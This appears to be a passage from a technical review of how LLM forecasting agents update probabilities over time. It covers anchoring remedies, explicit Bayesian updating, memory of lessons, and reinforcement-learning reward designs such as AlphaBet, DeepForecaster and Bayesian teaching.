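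A smaller difference could also matter: LEAP's models judge one item at a time with a few fixed labels, while Murphy's model rates the combined results of a whole search on an eleven-point scale. Fixed labels limit the damage from a bad judgement, but they are crude. On one type of question, "strong support" corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5.7 before any discounts. If the committee vote, whose true ratio is 3, got that label, it would raise the bill's probability from 30% to 71% instead of 56%.

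A more basic weakness of judging items separately is that some evidence matters only in combination. Suppose one article reports that the leadership will hold a vote only if the finance minister agrees, and another reports that she has agreed. Neither means much alone, but together they are strong evidence that the vote will happen. A model that is given one article at a time can't combine them the way Murphy's agent combined the WorldAtlas clues. This limits LEAP's approach, but it can't explain all of the poor performance of Murphy's best explicit version, which does give the model earlier evidence.

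A direct test would run both systems and the single prompt on the same stored evidence, with the same model and prior. Until someone does this, LEAP's results are a good reason to try explicit updating instead of a single prompt, but not a good reason to replace an agent's notes with explicit updating.

### Carrying lessons instead of estimates

An agent can also carry knowledge from one question to another. *ForecastCompass* sorts questions into categories and keeps two kinds of guidance for each category. The first lists the factors that tend to matter, along with the evidence to check, common mistakes and the usual effect on the probability. The second explains how to turn strong, weak or conflicting evidence into a probability. For a question about an app's ranking next week, the guidance might be to look at recent changes in rank and to be wary of relying on general popularity.

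After questions resolve, the model writes a second analysis using evidence from after the outcome, compares it with the original forecast and revises the guidance. This memory gave better average Brier scores and calibration than no memory or several general-purpose memory systems in tests with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two benchmarks.

Such guidance contains no earlier estimate of the current question, so the agent has no old number to anchor on. The agent can still learn the wrong lesson, especially since hindsight analysis is unreliable. In one set of results, a model that could read evidence from after the outcome still had a Brier score of 0.109, compared with 0.150 for the ordinary forecaster. General lessons also can't replace notes on a particular question, because they don't record which news the agent has already counted.

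### Remedies for anchoring

The simplest way to stop an agent from anchoring on its old forecast is to remove the old probability from its notes and keep the evidence. Murphy does this in his explicit updates, where he gives the rating model the notes without their probability so that the current estimate cannot influence its judgement. He did not compare this with leaving the probability in. The nearest test on successive dates is by Tao and colleagues, where Gemini did no better when it reread all the search results without its old forecast. That test also removed the notes, so it does not isolate the effect of removing the probability.

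Deleting the probability from an agent's notes may leave other traces of the earlier estimate. In one of Murphy's examples, a question about NextEra Energy's share price, the notes without their probability still list a "combined estimate of 0.41" from a statistical tool as evidence. An agent's notes could also include statements that the event is unlikely or that the case against it is stronger. Ni's experiments suggest that old arguments can keep a model on a mistaken answer, so a designer should remove conclusions as well as numerical estimates and keep dated facts with their sources.

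LEAP's records are close to this. They consist of a prior and a list of items with their likelihoods, and the final probability follows from the formula. On a later date, the agent could judge only the new articles, remove outdated items and recalculate, without seeing its earlier forecast. If a source turns out to be wrong, the harness can delete that item and calculate exactly how much the forecast changes. Chen and colleagues use such deletions to explain forecasts, but they did not test the system on successive dates. LEAP would also need an item for the passage of time, since a month without news produces no article to judge.

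Another option is to make a fresh forecast first, then combine it with the old one using the weighting formula from the theory. This keeps the old number away from the model while still using the information in it. Murphy tested a similar method that moved the average of several runs towards the market price or base rate, or towards 50% where neither was available, and moved it further when the runs disagreed more. On ForecastBench, without market prices or base rates, leaving the average unchanged worked best. This result does not count against combining with an old forecast, which should contain more information than a default of 50%. But disagreement between runs is evidently not a sufficient reason to move the average towards whatever number is available.

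Of these remedies, averaging several runs has the best support, but as a way to reduce noise. An earlier version of Murphy's paper reports results on market questions, using a logarithmic score that gives 0 to a 50% forecast and 100 to a perfect one. One run scored 63.6, the average of three scored 68.8, and the average of five scored 70.9, so most of the benefit came from the first two extra runs. A designer should also discard failed runs before averaging. If four runs give 95% and a failed one counts as 50%, the average drops to 86%.

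Averaging cannot remove an error that every run shares, and it helps little when most runs share it. On the WorldAtlas question, four of the five runs missed the importance of the static maps, so the one good run made little difference to the average. Anchoring is a shared error if every run sees the same old forecast. In the earlier example, where an old forecast of 56% pulled the answer from 80% to 68%, five runs would also average about 68%, and their agreement would make the forecast look more reliable than it is. Averaging can help with anchoring only if the runs don't see the old forecast.

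An agent can also record in advance what would change its estimate. With the bill at 56%, it could write in its May notes that a postponement would lower the forecast to 39% and that no postponement by early June would raise it to 63%. The agent can check this plan immediately, because the average of the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, should equal the current forecast. On the earlier assumptions, a postponement has a 29% chance, which gives an average of 56%. When the postponement comes, the agent has a planned response and is less likely to explain the news away.

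But the planned 39% depends on the old 56%, so a mistake in the original forecast would carry over. It is safer to record the likelihood ratio, here one half, and the reason for it. The agent can then apply the ratio to a fresh estimate that does not yet include the postponement. The open questions in Murphy's notes and the typical effects in *ForecastCompass* are steps toward such a record, but both studies tested them only in combination with other features. A test on successive dates would have to vary only the recorded triggers and check whether the agents that had them moved closer to the right forecast when the news arrived.

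## Training studies: does accuracy on single forecasts teach good updating?

Besides telling an agent how to update, designers can train it on past questions, using the outcomes to correct it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes forecasts, receives a reward for each, and gradually does more of whatever led to higher rewards. Each reward normally depends on a single forecast, which in theory can be enough to teach good updating. The training studies so far don't show whether this works in practice, because they measured accuracy but not whether forecasts moved by the right amount between dates.

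### Why accuracy could be enough

The Brier score is proper, so on any date a model gets the best expected reward by reporting the correct probability given the information available. In the bill example, a model that did this would forecast 56% on 12 May and 39% on 4 June. It would have updated correctly without being trained specifically to update. A series of such forecasts is a martingale, so its expected excess movement is zero. The same outcome can score both forecasts, even though they differ, because each is correct given the information available on its date.

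*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to agents that search for their own evidence. It divides the shortfall in an agent's expected score into two gaps. The information gap is between the best forecast given everything published by the forecast date and the best forecast given what the agent found. The reporting gap is between the best forecast given what the agent found and the forecast it submitted. With the Brier score, each gap is an expected squared distance, and training on the score reduces their sum. If both gaps are zero on every date, the forecasts are coherent.

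Closing only the reporting gap isn't enough. Suppose a question starts at 50% and two independent articles exist, one with a likelihood ratio of 3 and one with a ratio of one third. They cancel out, so the right forecast is still 50%. An agent that starts fresh each day and finds only one of them will say 75% on some days and 25% on others. Each forecast is the best possible given the one article the agent read, yet every switch between 75% and 25% adds 0.25 to its movement. To stop the swings, the agent would need to find both articles or remember the one it read before, not judge each article better.

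### Equal scores, different updating

No real forecaster closes both gaps, and among imperfect forecasters the score doesn't distinguish good updating from bad. Suppose the correct probability stays at 50% for 30 days. One forecaster is off by 10 points each day, up or down at random. Another says 60% every day. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for the correct probability. But the first forecaster's expected total movement before the outcome is 0.58, while the second's is zero.

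A total score adds up one term per date, and each term depends only on that date's error. The relationship between errors on different dates therefore doesn't affect the score, but it does matter to users. Someone who averages the first forecaster's last ten numbers will get close to 50%, while averaging can't help with the second forecaster. Someone who changes plans whenever the forecast changes would prefer the second.

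Training that removed all errors would fix both forecasters, but the incentive to reduce errors weakens as they shrink. A five-point error worsens the expected score by only 0.0025. If the right answer to every question is 50%, it takes about 1,600 resolved questions for the average score difference between a forecaster who says 50% and one who says 55% to reach twice its standard error. AlphaBet, a method from Ye, Zhang and colleagues, trains on 1,028 events. Yet independent daily errors of five points would produce more movement over two months than all the news on a typical question.

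Most training also never has an agent return to a question. Ye, Zhang and colleagues list several earlier methods that train a model on evidence collected in advance for a single date, including the one in *Training LLMs to predict world events* by Jeen and Aitchison (2026). This training doesn't include the model's own earlier forecasts, so the model gets no practice in deciding how much to trust them.

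Including the old forecast in the prompt during training would help, because a model would then score best by giving that forecast its proper weight. But the proper weight depends on how reliable the old forecasts in training were. If both forecasts have run-to-run noise of 9.4 points and news typically moves the answer by 8 points, the best weight on the new estimate is 0.63. If the trained agent is later given an old forecast that is 45 points off and applies the same weight, it will end up 17 points off. The best weight on the new estimate would then be about 0.96, which would leave the agent 2 points off.

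Training on fixed dates also cannot teach an agent when to search for new information, because the agent never makes that choice and incurs no penalty for a search that finds nothing.

### Rewards for a whole series

A trainer who wants to reward updating directly has to turn a series of forecasts into a reward. Let $S_t = -(p_t - Y)^2$ be the score on day $t$, where higher is better. The trainer could reward the final score $S_T$, the average of the daily scores, or the improvement at each step, $S_t - S_{t-1}$.

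Rewarding improvement sounds closest to rewarding good updates. But when the improvements are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(S_t - S_{t-1}) = S_T - S_0$$

The total depends only on the first and last forecasts, so an agent gains nothing by updating early and benefits from making its first forecast as bad as possible.

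The table shows both effects for a 90-day question that starts at 50%. News on day 30 is worth 0.04 in expected score. The last column shows an agent that first forecasts 100%, although it believes the probability is 50%, and corrects the forecast the next day.

| Reward | Gain from updating on day 30 | Gain from waiting until day 80 | Gain from a bad opening forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |
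| Average daily score | 0.027 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| Sum of improvements | 0.040 | 0.040 | +0.250 |
| Sum of improvements, discounted by 2% a day | 0.022 | 0.008 | +0.250 |

The average daily score, which is essentially the rule that the human forecasting tournament used, is the only one of the four that encourages early updates without encouraging a bad start. Discounting later improvements restores some of the incentive to update early. Another method is to multiply each improvement by the number of days the new forecast will stand:

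$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)(S_t - S_{t-1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t - T S_0$$

This is the sum of the daily scores minus a term for the first forecast. The trainer can remove the incentive to make a bad first forecast by measuring the first improvement from a number the agent doesn't control, such as a base rate or a market price.

Rewarding improvements is still useful when only the final score matters, because a research session may include 50 searches and a reward at the end doesn't show which of them helped. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in the game of 20 Questions. They rewarded each question by how much its answer increased the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the secret word. A model with 4 billion parameters found the word in 33.7% of games after this training, compared with 24.4%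 when the main reward was for winning.

Auzina and colleagues count only increases, so that a temporary fall in confidence doesn't lower the reward. The rewards then no longer add up to the last value minus the first, and a forecaster could increase its total reward by changing its mind repeatedly. If the event happens, the forecaster who jumps at random between 40% and 60% would earn ln 1.5, or 0.41, for each rise and lose nothing for each fall. Over 30 days it would earn about 2.9 on average, while a forecaster who moved steadily from 50% to certainty would earn 0.69.

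This is a smaller danger in 20 Questions, where most answers are facts about a fixed word and a penalty for extra turns discourages padding. In the researchers' trials, the version without negative rewards trained most stably. News often points toward the wrong outcome before a question resolves, so using this reward for dated forecasts would be risky. Auzina and colleagues trained models to choose questions and did not test how the models revise dated forecasts.

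*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) describes another reward for long tasks, which combines a score for the final result with one that compares individual steps made from the same stated belief. This trains how the agent forms a belief as well as what it does next. For a forecasting agent, this could mean rewarding the notes as well as the probability, but the method is for agent tasks in general, not forecasts.

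### Copying another model's research

Ye and colleagues tried the simplest form of training, imitation, on *Forecast-Dojo*'s earlier events. They recorded a large model, Qwen3-235B, researching and forecasting 1,028 events, then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to reproduce the records, including the reasoning and searches.

On the 230 later events, the small model's Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749, on Brier's original scale. That is a large improvement, but the model started out much worse than giving every answer the same probability, which scores 0.771, and ended only slightly better. On yes/no questions, its score fell from 0.704 to 0.539, which is still worse than the 0.50 for always forecasting 50%. The trained model also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4, so part of the gain may come from doing more research.

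This kind of training teaches the small model to imitate the large one, including any tendency to overreact or stay too close to old views. It does not reward forecasts for being right. The evaluation scored individual forecasts, and Ye and colleagues did not measure how the trained model's forecasts changed from date to date.

### AlphaBet: rewards on several dates

AlphaBet uses the same 1,028 training events but rewards the model, GLM-4.5-Air, for accuracy. On each date, the model searches stored news and submits probabilities. Its reward is the negative Brier score, with small deductions for formatting errors. In one version the model starts fresh on each date, in another it carries belief notes forward, and in a third it trains on only one date per event.

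| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score, *Forecast-Dojo* | Top answer correct | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 |
| Untrained, in Murphy's harness | 0.671 | 45.8% | 0.592 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates, with notes | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 |
| Trained on several dates, without notes | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 |

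FutureX is a separate set of 343 questions with one forecast date each. The comparison slightly favors Murphy's harness, because the researchers averaged four of its forecasts before scoring but scored the other agents' forecasts individually.

Training on several dates was clearly better than training on one. Ye, Zhang and colleagues present this as a benefit of seeing the same event at different times, but the larger number of training tasks could also explain it. The multi-date version without notes treats each combination of question and date as a separate task, so nothing in its training connects the dates, and it has 3,965 tasks to learn from instead of 1,028. Both versions trained on the same number of tasks per step, so the single-date version repeated each task nearly four times as often and could have overfit. Training on 3,965 different events, each on one date, would show whether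 the repeated events or the extra examples caused the improvement.

The benefit was largest for early forecasts, at 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away, compared with 0.017 in the last three days. The model trained on several dates therefore starts from better forecasts and has less to correct later. Judging updating by improvement from first to last forecast would have ranked it below the less accurate model.

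### Better starting points or better use of evidence?

Another AlphaBet experiment comes closer to measuring an update. Ye, Zhang and colleagues saved the articles that the agent found before and after training. They gave these articles to several models that could not search, and also had each model forecast from the question alone.

| Model making the forecast | Question only | Untrained agent's articles | Trained agent's articles |
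|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model forecast better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016, so training taught the agent to search somewhat better. Most of the improvement came from better forecasting. When both models used the untrained agent's articles, the trained model scored 0.060 better than the untrained one. More than half of that advantage was present without any articles, so training improved the model's starting estimates.

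The rest appears only when the models read the news articles, which improved the untrained model's score by 0.099 and the trained model's by 0.123. This is the best evidence that training on outcomes improves how a model responds to new information. It doesn't show whether the trained model changes its forecast by the right amount, since underreaction and overreaction can improve the score equally. The models made the two forecasts separately, so the experiment doesn't test how they update when they can see an earlier forecast.

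### Notes without credit

Carrying notes did not help AlphaBet. It scored 0.630 with notes and 0.626 without them, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Training with notes also took about 2.3 times as long per step.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training gave the notes no credit for helping later. The notes from 12 May affect the forecast on 4 June, but what the model wrote on 12 May is rewarded only for that day's forecast and for following the required format. The model can learn to read its old notes well, because each day's score depends on that. Training gives it little incentive to record an open question or a doubt about a source that would matter only in June. Adding later scores to the reward for earlier notes would address this, but the researchers leave that for future work.

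They report scores and accuracy but not movement or slopes, though their test forecasts should be enough to calculate both. The test set has 797 forecast dates for 230 events, which gives 567 changes between consecutive dates. The agent also forecast four times on each date, so an analyst could measure run-to-run noise directly. For the version without notes, the analyst could subtract this noise from the movement and see whether training reduced the excess movement that remains. The version with notes would need more care, because each run carries its own earlier errors forward.

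### A training detail that can teach overreaction

AlphaBet's training algorithm, GRPO, has the model try each task 16 times and compares each reward with the average of the 16. Standard GRPO also divides the difference by the rewards' standard deviation, which undermines the proper score.

Suppose a model's forecasts on a yes/no question cluster closely around $p$. If the event happens, the spread of their Brier scores is proportional to $1-p$, and if it doesn't, to $p$. Dividing by the spread therefore gives too much weight to whichever outcome the model already expects. If the right probability is $q$, the formula that Ye, Zhang and colleagues derive reduces in this case to

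$$\text{target odds} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that correctly says 70% is pushed towards 84%, because when $p = q$ the target has twice the correct log odds. Doubling the log odds of every forecast also doubles every update, measured in log odds. In the bill example, the correct move from 30% to 56% would become a move from 16% to 62%. A method that rewards only single forecasts can therefore train a model to overreact.

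The researchers tested the division with two kinds of reward. When they rewarded the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, the final Brier score was worse with the division (0.779) than without it (0.687). The share of correct top answers did not differ significantly, so measuring only that share would not have revealed the harm. AlphaBet's main versions leave the division out.

### DeepForecaster: rewards for the reasoning

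In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained their DeepForecaster models without using outcomes, because outcomes are slow to arrive and partly a matter of luck. The models start from Qwen3.6, which has 35 billion parameters. The agent researches in segments. At the end of each segment it writes its probabilities, evidence, search history and next steps into its notes, and the harness deletes everything else. Another model, GLM-5.2, then grades the segment without knowing the outcome.

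The grader scores 15 items from 0 to 2, in five groups (search, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes). One item covers whether the size and direction of a revision fit the new evidence. An unsupported jump scores 0, but an unchanged forecast can score 2 if nothing relevant has appeared. A revision that comes from rethinking old evidence can also score 2. This is a sensible definition of good updating, and it doesn't reward change for its own sake.

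However, this item makes up a small part of the reward. The total runs from 0 to 1, and losing both points on the item lowers it by 0.067, while a fabricated fact or a distorted note sets the whole reward to −1. An agent would therefore lose far more by inventing a source than by overreacting to a real one, although an unsupported jump in the forecast might also lose points on related items.

The grader doesn't have the right probability either. It can flag a jump from 30% to 80% after an irrelevant article, but it relies on its own estimate to decide whether a committee vote justifies 56% or 70%. If GLM-5.2 tends to overrate weak news, the training will teach the forecaster to overrate it too.

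To support their approach, Chai and colleagues prove that rewards for each segment can make training less noisy than a reward at the end, without changing the average direction of training. The proof assumes that each reward equals the change in the expected final score. They describe this as a theoretical target and don't show that the grades meet it.

They also examined 150 research runs on 30 questions and found that runs with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without them. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning. But 30 questions is a small sample, and the result could also mean that many of the errors did not matter much.

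### DeepForecaster's results

On 126 Polymarket questions, most of them due to resolve within a day or so, the Brier score on the one-probability scale improved at each stage. The untrained model scored 0.221 alone and 0.193 with the note-taking harness. Training on examples of good note-taking brought the score to 0.162, and training with graded rewards then brought it to 0.147 with PPO, the better of two algorithms. The market scored 0.134. Without the harness or the examples, the same rewards helped with GRPO, the other algorithm, but not with PPO. GRPO improved the untrained model's score to about 0.162, almost as good as the 0.160 it reached with the harness and examples, while PPO worsened it to about 0.238.

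Chai and colleagues then tracked the probabilities in the notes from the first to the last.

| Model and question set | Brier score, first notes | Brier score, last notes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ForecastBench | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| PPO, FutureX | 0.153 | 0.133 |
| PPO, Polymarket | 0.177 | 0.147 |
| GRPO, ForecastBench | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| GRPO, FutureX | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| GRPO, Polymarket | 0.187 | 0.153 |

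The revisions usually helped. On ForecastBench, though, the GRPO version's average confidence in its preferred answer rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its score got slightly worse, which looks like entrenchment. The researchers don't report these figures for the model before graded training, so the table doesn't show whether the rewards improved its revisions or only its forecasts in general.

Two runs that the paper describes in detail show large corrections. Asked whether Airbnb's share price would reach $188 during a certain week, the agent began at 98% because it had found a reported high of $189.33. It dropped to 45% after learning that only prices after the prediction market's creation counted, and the question resolved to no. In the other run, the agent first gave a 4% chance that a television episode would include the word "leprechaun". It rose to 95% after discovering that a main character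 was half leprechaun, and the episode did include the word.

Both revisions were reasonable, but the opening forecasts were too confident. A coherent forecaster who starts at 4% should later reach 95% at most about one time in 24. The agent also saw a market price in each case, which may have prompted part of the change.

The agent made all of these revisions within one research session, so Chai and colleagues' results do not show whether penalizing unsupported jumps improves its updates when real news arrives later.

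### Learning from known probabilities

A more direct way to teach updating is to use problems for which the right probability is known. The trainer can then reward a model for matching that probability instead of the outcome. A five-point error is visible on a single problem, whereas detecting it in the earlier example takes about 1,600 outcomes.

In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues trained models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian that learns a user's preferences over several interactions. They call this approach Bayesian teaching. It concerns updating from repeated evidence, but the evidence is a user's choices rather than dated news.

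The method could teach skills that a model learns only slowly from outcomes. A trainer could simulate a question with a deadline and reward the model for lowering its forecast by the right amount on days without news. The trainer could also put old forecasts of varying quality in the prompt, with all or part of the evidence, and reward the model for weighting each forecast properly. A model that had seen many bad old forecasts in training would have less reason to assume that the next one is reliable.

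Artificial problems would be harder to use for teaching a model how strong a news report is as evidence. They state the likelihood ratio or let the trainer calculate it, but nobody can calculate it for a committee vote. Training on real outcomes teaches this more directly, so the two methods may work best together.
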